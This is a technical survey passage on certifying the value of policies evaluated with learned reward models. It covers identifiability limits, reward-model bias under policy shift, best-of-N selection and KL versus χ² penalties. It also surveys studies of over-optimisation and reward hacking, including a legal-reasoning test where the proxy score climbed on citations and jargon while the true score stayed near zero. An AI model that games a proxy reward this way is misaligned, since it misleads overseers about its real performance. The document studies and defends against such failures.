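Imagine two worlds. In both, the same customers send the same requests, each policy has the same action probabilities, and A solves 60% of problems. The raters see the same pairs of answers and choose between them in the same way, because they judge only the text and never learn whether the customer's problem was solved. The only difference is that B solves 80% of problems in the first world and 40% in the second, so the new policy's value is 0.78 in the first and 0.42 in the second.

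Everything that went into the reward model and simulator has the same distribution in both worlds. A procedure that computes a bound $L$ from these inputs must therefore produce the same distribution of bounds in both. This remains true if the procedure uses random numbers, since those don't depend on B's success rate either. Writing $P_{80}$ and $P_{40}$ for probabilities in the two worlds,

$$P_{80}(L > 0.42) = P_{40}(L > 0.42) \le \delta.$$

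The equality holds because the inputs are the same, and the inequality follows from applying the definition of a certificate to the 40% world. Therefore, even if B actually solves 80% of problems, a valid procedure can put the floor above 0.42 for at most one dataset in twenty.

The same reasoning applies to every world consistent with the inputs, so the worst of them sets the limit. If the inputs allow a world where B always fails, the new policy succeeds there only through A, and its value is $0.10 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. A valid procedure can therefore return more than 0.06 only on the 5% of datasets where it may err. Importance sampling had the same limit in the previous section, when the log had no B's. Here the log may contain many B's, but the procedure doesn't use their outcomes.

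Collecting more comparisons would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Better accuracy on held-out comparisons would not help either, because a reward model scores equally well on that test whether B solves 80% of problems or 40%. The prediction of 0.78 may be exactly right, but the inputs give the designers no evidence that it is.

A guarantee that leaves out the worst case has to state an assumption that answers experienced raters like will not fail every time. The comparisons can't confirm this, because they contain raters' preferences but no customer outcomes. The assumption still seems plausible, which is a good reason to take the prediction seriously, and a designer who believed it strongly might reasonably run a small trial.

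Even a few real outcomes would make the two worlds distinguishable. If B's true success rate is 80%, the best possible 95% procedure could certify a value above 0.42 in 10% of cases with one recorded outcome for B, and in about 86% with ten.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

The argument fails if the designers can exclude the bad worlds in advance. The simplest of several ways to do this is to use a known lower limit on the reward. If they know that B succeeds at least a fraction $b$ of the time, the floor rises from 0.06 to $0.06 + 0.9b$. With a minimum of 30%, the floor would be 0.33. To raise it to the old policy's 0.59, they would need to know that B succeeds at least 59% of the time, which is nearly what they are trying to find out.

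Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) treats missing overlap as a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the policy's value. It reports the range of values that fit the data under a stated smoothness assumption. This approach generalizes earlier work by the economist Charles Manski, which assumed only that outcomes lie within known limits.

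For example, suppose the old policy gave B only to short requests, and B solved 80% of them. Half of all requests are long. With no further assumption, B might fail on every long request, so the new policy's floor is $0.06 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.42$, ignoring sampling error. If request length changes B's success rate by at most 20 percentage points, B solves at least 60% of long requests, and the floor rises to 0.69. That would be enough to justify the switch. But the whole increase depends on the 20-point limit, which the log can't confirm because no long request ever got B. Records of A on short and long requests could be used to estimate how much length matters for A, but applying that estimate to B would be a further assumption.

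Designers can also assume a correct model class. For example, they might assume that the chance of success follows a particular formula in a few features of the answer, such as its length and the number of steps it gives the customer. If the formula is right, enough outcomes for other answers would determine its coefficients and therefore B's success rate, so at most one of the two worlds could fit. Designers could instead assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true success rate as the score. Pukdee and colleagues showed that when the choices don't follow the formula, more comparisons only bring the fit closer to the wrong target.

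Each of these assumptions needs evidence from outside the model. The minimum success rate might come from a trial elsewhere, and the effect of length from an experiment that gave B to some long requests. A good fit to the comparisons can't support an assumption, because the model would fit them equally well if the assumption were false.

### What preferences leave undetermined

Even if the raters' judgments matched the true reward perfectly and the designers had unlimited comparisons, the usual kind of comparison could not provide an absolute bound. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no learning algorithm can determine from that data which is correct. This ambiguity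 is harmful only if the two functions imply different answers to the question at hand.

The first section mentioned that adding a constant to every score changes no Bradley–Terry prediction. When raters compare only answers to the same request, the constant can differ from request to request:

$$\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y') + c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

In a one-step problem, every policy's average score then shifts by the average of $c(x)$. The difference between two policies stays the same because both scores are averaged over the same requests. But the comparisons don't determine the average score itself, so a direct estimate of 0.78 fits them no better than 0.28 or 5.78 would.

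In a many-step problem, separate constants can upset the ranking too. If customers ask more follow-up questions after B, a policy that prefers B has longer conversations and collects more of the constants. Its total score could go up simply because there are more turns to add. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this, but it leaves a subtler freedom called *potential shaping*. Give each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first:

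$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over starting situations. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations do not constrain $\Phi$ at all, even if the expert's errors follow a known formula. Comparisons of complete trajectories, including pairs with different starting situations, constrain $\Phi$ to be the same in every starting situation but do not determine its value there.

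Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of the reward. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one trajectory over another depends on $\beta$ times the difference in return, where $\beta$ measures how reliably raters notice differences. Suppose raters prefer B to A 88% of the time, so that $\beta$ times the difference is 2. B's success rate is then 20 percentage points higher than A's if $\beta$ is 10, but only 5 points higher if $\beta$ is 40. The new policy uses B for 85 more requests in every hundred, so the same comparisons are consistent with an expected gain of either 17 or about 4 solved problems per hundred requests.

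Perfectly consistent raters would make this worse. They would always choose the better trajectory, however small its advantage, so their choices would show the order of the returns but not the gaps between them. Designers can learn about the gaps from random mistakes if they know exactly how the mistakes arise.

Even comparisons between whole policies would not be enough to certify a policy. Skalse and colleagues consider an ideal rater who can say which of any two probability distributions over trajectories has the higher average return. These comparisons would show whether the new policy beats the old one, but they would not determine the zero point or scale of the returns, so they couldn't show that a policy solves at least half of all requests.

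Richer comparisons can determine the zero point. If $\beta$ is known and raters can compare any pieces of trajectories, including a single step against an empty trajectory with a return of zero, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step. In effect, the raters also judge whether each step is better than nothing. This result assumes that people make these choices exactly as the formula requires, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

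Most of these ambiguities do no harm in training, where the aim is to find the best policy, because shifting every policy's score by the same amount doesn't change which one is best. This may explain why developers can use reward models successfully for years without noticing the problem, which appears when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold.

Reward functions that fit the same simulator demonstrations can also disagree about real performance when the simulator's dynamics differ from the real ones. Suppose half of simulated customers ask a follow-up question after B. One reward function gives 1 when there is no follow-up and 0 when there is, and another does the reverse. Both give B an average of 0.5 in the simulator, so demonstrations recorded there could fit either. If 90% of real customers ask a follow-up, the averages become 0.1 and 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally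 that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward function can fit the original data equally well and have any average reward in the real environment. The result applies to demonstrations, where the reward may depend on what happens next. It doesn't cover raters who compare the trajectories themselves, since they see whether a follow-up occurred.

### Certifying the predicted reward

Real logs don't solve the problem if the designers score them with the reward model. As the first section noted, a bound computed from logged scores covers only the average score. For the support assistant, the reweighted scores have the expected value

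$$0.95 \times \tfrac{0.10}{0.95} \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{0.90}{0.05} \times 0.8 = 0.78.$$

With 10,000 requests in the expected proportions, the empirical Bernstein lower bound is about 0.68. This is a valid bound on the new policy's mean predicted reward, but it is 0.26 higher than the policy's true success rate of 0.42. With 1,000 requests, the bound would be about 0.36, which happens to be below the true rate. As the log grows, the bound approaches the mean predicted reward of 0.78 and is almost certain to exceed the true rate.

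Landesberg and Narayan observed this kind of failure with language models. They used a cheap judge to evaluate five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of different models. Over 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals computed from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value. The grades treated as true came from GPT-5, a stronger language model, so the test measures how well one model's scores stand in for another's, and people's judgments might differ from both.

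They also give the exact error, which is the average of $Y - f$ *under the target policy*, where $Y$ is the real grade and $f$ the predicted one. A small average under the logging policy doesn't guarantee a small one under a policy that writes different responses, and the next section covers how large the error can become. In their test, predictions calibrated on one policy's responses remained accurate on average for three others, but for a deliberately unhelpful policy, the real grades were 0.31 lower than predicted. They found this by collecting some real grades for that policy, which is the kind of evidence the two-worlds argument requires.

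A formal guarantee can have the same limitation. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model of helpfulness and another of harm, each from human comparisons. They use part of the prompts to train a language model under a strict limit on predicted harm. On the remaining prompts, they generate responses and compute an upper confidence bound on the average predicted harm:

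$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ predictions and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. If $U$ is at most zero, the algorithm returns the trained model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

The held-back prompts keep the test independent of the training, and the algorithm can decline to return a model, as a sound procedure must. If the normal approximation behind Student's t-distribution holds, the test limits how often a model passes when its average *predicted* harm is above zero. The proof defines safety by that average, so a dangerous response that looks harmless to raters counts as safe.

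The threshold of zero is a separate problem. Chittepu and colleagues build on *Safe RLHF* (2023), which also asks raters whether each response is safe. It trains the harm model to score unsafe responses above an imagined response on the border between safe and unsafe, and safe responses below it. These extra labels tie zero to the raters' idea of the border. Chittepu and colleagues use only comparisons, so adding 1 to every predicted harm leaves the fit unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Their test therefore controls the error rate relative to a zero that the comparisons don't determine.

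### When human rankings are the outcome

When designers want to know what people would prefer, recorded preferences are real outcomes. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. For each prompt, a policy draws a ranked list of $K$ responses from $L$ candidates, and a person ranks the same $K$ responses by preference. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the person's first choice. Unlike a raw reward score, this probability has a definite zero and scale.

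The direct method fits the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, and averages the model's predicted success rate over lists sampled from the new policy. The averaging step needs only those samples. Ordinary importance sampling reweights the logged lists instead, so it needs the probability of each one under both policies, and the weights become extreme because there are so many possible orderings.

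Their improved method, SetIPS, uses the fact that, in the Plackett–Luce model, a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list and not on their order. For each logged set $S$ with favourite $a^*$, the new policy would have put the favourite first with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a^* \mid x)}{\sum_{a \in S}\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}.$$

SetIPS averages these probabilities, weighting each by how much more likely the new policy was than the logging policy to produce that *set*. There are fewer sets than orderings, so the weights vary less. If every list contains all the candidates, both policies always produce the same set and every weight is 1.

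In simulations with seven candidates, the estimators that used the reward model did best when the model had the correct form. Bhargava and colleagues then added noise to the features that determined the true rewards, so the fitted model could no longer match those rewards. As the noise increased, the direct method's error rose above that of the importance-sampling methods.

The real-data test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from popular language models, ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. The reward model was a simple function of numerical summaries of the text, and Bhargava and colleagues describe it as misspecified. They treated the language model Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3, which become harder to evaluate as the share of Llama3 grows. SetIPS had the smallest error for lists of more than two responses. Ordinary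 importance sampling had the largest error at every list length, so correct weighting alone did not guarantee a good estimate.

The direct method did well only for lists of two. For most prompts, the best two responses each had a success rate close to 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 would have been accurate. Reweighting therefore had no benefit here and only added variance. This result does favour the direct method, since a biased estimate with little variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one. But it is little evidence of the reward model's quality, because the task hardly required a reward model.

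Their value measures only agreement within the policy's own list, so a policy could produce seven poor responses and still score well by putting the least bad one first. SetIPS also requires that list order not affect raters. If raters tend to favour whatever they read first, the method is biased even with correct action probabilities. The experiments report average errors but no lower bounds.

### Ratings that arrive at the end

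In many-step problems, people often give a single rating at the end of an episode. Importance sampling can use that rating directly, but must multiply it by the weight of the entire trajectory. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) try to reduce the resulting variance by dividing the rating among the steps. A neural network assigns each step a reward so that the discounted rewards add up to the recorded rating. Per-decision importance sampling or another standard method then uses those rewards.

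Gao and colleagues note that the same rating can be divided among the steps in many ways. To choose one, they encourage the network to give similar rewards to similar situations, and they use a second network, trained on the logs, to measure similarity. The choice matters because per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that step.

A two-step version of the support task shows how much the placement of the reward can matter. Suppose customers give a rating of 1 if the second answer is A, and 0 otherwise. The new policy would choose A second only 10% of the time, so its value is 0.10. If the reconstruction puts the whole reward on the second step, the expected estimate is also 0.10. If it puts the reward on the first step, the weights no longer correct for the second answer, which the old policy chose to be A 95% of the time, so the expected estimate is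 0.95. Both reconstructions reproduce every logged rating, but a tight lower bound computed with the reward on the first step would be far above the true value.

Gao and colleagues tested the method with four Parkinson's patients, whose brain implants adjusted the strength of stimulation every two seconds for at least ten minutes. The human return combined the patient's rating with measures of hand speed and tremor. For each patient there were six target policies, and more than 100 minutes of clinical testing established the real return of each. The mean absolute errors, on the paper's scale, were:

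| Patient | Importance sampling, reconstructed rewards | Importance sampling, rating on last step | Learned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The last column shows a direct estimate, in which a learned model of the patient generates the final return. This estimate did worst for every patient. The reconstruction helped a great deal for three of the four patients.

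The trial also shows how far a convenient reward can be from what patients experience. The implant's policies learned from a reward consisting only of penalties, based on a brain signal and battery use. For all four patients, the policy with the second-best return by that measure had the worst human return. The linear correlation between the two returns was negative for every patient, from −0.28 to −0.60, so policies with fewer penalties tended to have lower human returns. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the sensor-based reward being all penalties while human returns are positive, but that can't be the reason, because shifting a scale doesn't change a correlation.

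A second experiment studied a tutoring system for a university statistics course. It used logs from 1,148 students to predict exam improvement under four policies that the system used with another 140 students the following year. With importance sampling, the reconstruction reduced the error from 0.77 to 0.57 and raised the rank correlation from 0.4 to 0.8. But with only four policies, one mistake at the top of the ranking can cause a large loss. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would have lost 41% of the best policy's value, compared with 36% without the reconstruction.

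In a simulated dialogue about images, the reconstruction raised the importance-sampling error from 0.40 to 0.56, although the ranking improved. The standard errors were 0.27 and 0.12, so the increase may be due to chance. None of the three experiments includes a confidence bound. If the action probabilities are known, a bound on the human return could be computed from the whole rating, but in the brain-stimulation trial each importance weight would be a product of at least 300 ratios.

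## How reward error grows when the policy changes

Designers normally test a reward model on answers that the logging policy produced, then use it to predict the results of a policy that answers differently. The support assistant's reward model has an average error of 0.02 on the log, but its prediction for the new policy is 0.36 too high. An inequality relates these two errors.

### From error on the log to bias under the new policy

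Write $e(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r(x,a)$ for the reward model's error on answer $a$ to request $x$, where $r$ is the true average outcome. Without simulator error, the bias of the direct estimate is the average of $e$ under the target policy. Importance weights turn this into an average over the log, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}.$$

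The first factor is the square root of the mean squared weight, which also determines the effective sample size. The second factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the logged data. The equality requires overlap.

In the example, the error is 0 for A and 0.4 for B. The mean absolute error is $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$, and the root mean squared error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.16} = 0.089$. Multiplying the root mean squared error by the factor from the weights, $\sqrt{16.2} = 4.03$, gives 0.36, which is almost exactly the true bias.

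The bound is this tight because the errors are largest where the weights are largest. If the same root mean squared error came entirely from A, the bias would be only about 0.009. The designers can't tell from the two factors alone which case they are in, so the bound has to cover the worse one.

The multiplier grows quickly with the number of steps. It would be about 1,060 for a reward model that scores whole five-step conversations, so the model's root mean squared error would have to be around 0.0001 to keep the bound on the bias near 0.1.

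### What a held-out test can detect

Suppose the designers hold back part of the log, somehow know the true success rates there, and find that their reward model has a mean absolute error of 0.02. Another reward model that overrates every answer by 0.02 would have the same error, but its bias for the new policy would be 0.02 instead of 0.36.

Real records make the test less sensitive because each one contains a single success or failure rather than a success rate. The root mean squared error against these outcomes would be 0.498 for the example's reward model and 0.490 for a perfect one. Both figures come almost entirely from the randomness of single outcomes.

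Ranking accuracy has a similar weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it as the main metric for reward models, partly because it needs only preference labels. Suppose the old policy writes two answers to each request, and 90.5% of the time both are type A or both are type B. The reward model ranks all of these pairs correctly. In every mixed pair, the type A answer is better, but the model ranks the type B answer higher. The model is 90.5% accurate, even if the labels reflect real outcomes, but a policy that maximises its score will always choose type B.

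The designers would find the error quickly if they tested B separately, since fifty records are enough to tell 80% from 40%. But with free text, they would first have to know which kind of answer to check.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also argues that reward errors affect training differently, so treating them all as harmful is too crude. For example, underestimating the reward for an answer that the new policy avoids does little damage. The bound above ignores such differences, so a large value means only that the reward model might be badly wrong about the new policy.

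### When low error guarantees a good policy

Designers often use the reward model to produce the new policy as well as to evaluate it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error ensures that the resulting policy is good, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow a very bad policy.

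Lukas Fluri, the first author, explains the theorems in a summary of the paper. The test error $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean absolute error on the data distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. *Regret* is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. The distribution is "safe" for a given $\varepsilon$ and $L$ if, for every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$, the policy with the highest predicted return has regret below $L$.

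If $D$ gives every action some probability in every situation, a small enough error makes it safe. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} r}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. In the one-step support example, this reduces to $\varepsilon < 0.05L/\sqrt2$, because B makes up 5% of the log. Take $L = 1$, which asks only that training avoid the worst policy. Since the true success rates differ by 0.2, the formula requires a mean absolute error below 0.007.

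To rate B as highly as A, a reward model has to misjudge the difference between them by 0.2. Overrating B by 0.2 does this with the lowest average error, $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, so 0.01 is the exact limit here. The formula is therefore too strict by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, the largest factor possible under the paper's analysis. The example's reward model has an error of 0.02, twice the exact limit, and the policy that maximises its score always chooses B, the worst option.

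The limit on the mean absolute error is hard to meet because it scales with $\min D$, the probability of the rarest action. If only one answer in ten thousand were B, the limit would fall from 0.01 to 0.00002. A language model can produce so many responses that some must be far rarer than one in ten thousand.

Designers can't guarantee safety by fixing the acceptable error in advance, because a reward model can stay within that limit while overrating one rare bad answer. Suppose the assistant can also send any of 1,000 stock messages that solve nothing. Under any logging policy, at least one of these messages, call it C, makes up at most one in a thousand logged answers. Suppose a reward model scores C at 0.7 and everything else correctly. Its mean absolute error on the logged data is at most 0.0007, but the policy that maximises its score sends C every time and solves no problems.

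Fluri's general result is that if at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies have no actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because the data can't represent all of those policies well. The summary's example is a chatbot whose training data contain few harmful answers in some unusual style, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it, and Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case in practice. The theorems don't imply that a typical reward model will fail, but they do show that a low test error can't replace a certificate, which has to hold in the worst case too.

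### Staying close to the old policy

One remedy is to limit how far the new policy moves, but this reduces the possible benefit along with the possible harm. If the policy used B for 10% of requests instead of 90%, the bias would be 0.04, and the assistant would solve only one fewer problem per hundred than before. But if B really did succeed 80% of the time, the assistant would solve only one more per hundred.

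Developers usually apply such a limit as a penalty on the *KL divergence*, the logarithm of the importance weight averaged under the new policy. Training then maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times this divergence. Fluri and colleagues find that, with full support and a low enough reward error, the penalised policy does better than the reference policy if there was room for improvement. For any fixed error and penalty strength, however, some data distributions still permit large regret. They also show that preference training with a KL penalty can lead to large regret if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

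The stock message C shows how this can happen. Suppose the old policy sends C with probability $p$ and otherwise A, which the reward model correctly scores at 0.6. The best penalised policy multiplies each old probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales. For it to send C 90% of the time, the reward model has to give C a score of

$$0.6 + \lambda \ln\frac{9(1-p)}{p}.$$

A rarer C needs a higher score, but only logarithmically, while its contribution to the average error falls in proportion to $p$. The *χ² divergence*, which is the mean squared weight minus 1, behaves differently. It penalises the weight factor in the bias bound directly, and the score C needs grows like $1/p$. With both penalty strengths set to 0.1:

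| Share of C under old policy | Score C needs, KL penalty | Mean absolute error | Score C needs, χ² penalty | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 181 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 0.000002 | 180,000 | 0.18 |

The strengths of the two penalties aren't comparable, so the important difference is between the rows. From row to row, the average error needed to ruin the policy keeps shrinking under the KL penalty but stays at 0.18 under the χ² penalty. Capping scores at 1 would also help, since C would then make up only about 5% of answers in the first row under the KL penalty.

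In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for systems that choose among responses from a base model. With a suitable χ² penalty, the chosen responses fall short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times the product in the bias bound, calculated with that policy's weights. No method that uses only the base model and the reward model can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of that product. A KL penalty of any strength can fail to meet the χ² penalty's guarantee. To set the χ² penalty correctly, designers need to know the reward model's true error, so they need some real outcomes.

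*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a χ² penalty to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Let $\rho > 0$ be the correlation between predicted and true reward under the old policy. The part of the prediction that is uncorrelated with the true reward can mislead only as far as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows, so

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{predicted gain}}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

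where the $\sigma$'s are standard deviations under the old policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and gives the same penalty strength, $\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a policy shift as large as the support assistant's would need a predicted gain of more than 1.7 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The support assistant itself gets no guarantee, because its correlation is −1: B scores higher than A and succeeds less often. Only real outcomes would reveal that.

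### Choosing whatever scores highest

The discussion so far applies to any new policy, however it was chosen. When designers choose a policy because the reward model scores it highly, they tend to pick one that the model overrates, even if the model's errors average zero.

A common way to use a reward model, called *best-of-N*, shows this most directly. The system draws $N$ answers from the old policy and sends the one with the highest score. In the support example, it sends B whenever at least one of the $N$ answers is B:

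| Answers drawn | Share of B sent | Average score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Choosing the best of 45 draws from the old policy produces the new policy without retraining. The importance weight of a best-of-$N$ policy is at most $N$, so its mean square is also at most $N$, and the bias is at most $\sqrt N$ times the root mean squared error. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some problems. In their experiment with school mathematics problems, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while their penalised method kept its accuracy.

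Choosing among whole policies has the same effect. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of 0.59, and the reward model's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the selected policy's estimate averages about 0.715, which is 0.125 above its true value. With 1,000 candidates, the selected policy's estimate would average about 0.75.

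Selection is still useful if the candidates' true values differ. If those values also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner is better than the average candidate by about 0.09, which is half its estimated advantage of about 0.18.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an inequality that covers this kind of selection. If a quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the old policy, a new policy at KL divergence $K$ can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The paper applies this to true rewards, but it also holds for errors. The support assistant's policies have a KL divergence of about 2.4, so the bias could be at most 0.21 if the errors were normally distributed with their actual mean and standard deviation. The actual bias is 0.36 because the errors are all concentrated in one rare answer,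 so a designer who assumed normally distributed errors would underestimate the risk.

### Measured over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established a standard way to measure it. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

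More preference data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ reached on new prompts. Their theory predicts that this peak grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with $\log M$.

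A proxy score can keep rising after the gold score starts to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) to compute the proxy score, and measured a gold score on a separate set of hard health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72% and the gold score was below its peak. In a science version of the experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

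In a test of legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found no early improvement in the true score, which stayed near zero while the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls. The proxy was easy to exploit because its designers built it to reward surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The experiment therefore shows how bad the divergence can get, but not how often it happens with ordinary reward models.

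In most of these experiments the "true" score comes from another model, so the gap between the proxy and real outcomes could be larger.

### Training a new policy on an old reward model

Reward models can also fail for policies that are *less* skilled than the ones in their data. Many preference-learning systems train a policy and a reward model together, with raters comparing the policy's latest behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They then scored that policy by the true reward, which they knew because they had used it to generate the preferences.

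McKinney and colleagues varied how much training the original policy received while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, in a simulated running task called HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy but worsened the new policy, which started as a beginner. This is probably because a skilled policy produces mostly good behaviour, so the raters see few examples of the transition from bad to good that a beginner has to make. The researchers didn't see a significant effect of this kind in a small gridworld, and they caution that their tasks are simple.

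In McKinney and colleagues' gridworld, the original policy stayed in one room, so the data contained little about the other. Single reward models sometimes gave the other room falsely high scores, and some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduced the extreme scores, although it added no data about the second room.

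*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reported more success with retraining. New policies trained on its corrected reward functions performed near-optimally in traffic, glucose-monitoring and pandemic simulations. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both, which is in effect another limit on how far a policy may be optimised.

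Another remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though with diminishing gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes refitting the reward model without new labels, using the original comparisons but giving more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to produce.

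Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. For the support assistant, a pair of B's would have a weight of $18^2 = 324$. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the precision of unweighted training could take roughly 100,000 times as many comparisons under that bound.

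In their language-model experiments, they avoided such large weights by raising each one to the power 0.001. This would turn 324 into about 1.006, which corrects very little, though long responses can have far larger ratios. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the method still increased the share of summaries that a gold model rated above the reference, from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%.

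Much of that gain seems to come from another change Ackermann and colleagues make after each refit, which is to measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, and this change alone raised the score to 67.5%. Adding one refit of the reward model raised it only to 68.6%, and a second refit raised it to 71.7%.

Reweighting helps when a reward model is too simple to fit every response. It makes the model predict raters' judgments more accurately for the responses the new policy tends to give. It can't correct the support assistant's error, because the raters themselves prefer B.

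### Choosing on one part of the log and testing on another

When the log contains real outcomes, splitting it can completely remove selection bias. As with the truncation threshold, the designers use one part of the log to choose a policy and the other to compute its lower bound. Thomas and colleagues base *High Confidence Policy Improvement* on this split. They point out that testing two policies on the same data can double the error rate to $2\delta$, because either test may be wrong, and that a realistic search considers far more than two policies.

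The algorithm uses one-fifth of the trajectories to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated value among those it predicts will pass a later test. It then tests that candidate once on the remaining four-fifths and returns it only if the lower bound on its value reaches the required minimum. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

With little data, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the first part of the data but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict it to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. They choose the mixing proportion by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on some of the first part and checks on the rest. This again keeps the policy close to the old one, but here that only improves the chance of passing the test, which provides the guarantee.

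In the mountain-car problem, the exact bound certified an improvement using 900 trajectories, or 400 with the restricted search. Across all versions of the method on this problem, the algorithm wrongly classified a policy as safe in fewer than 0.6% of trials, under the permitted 5%.

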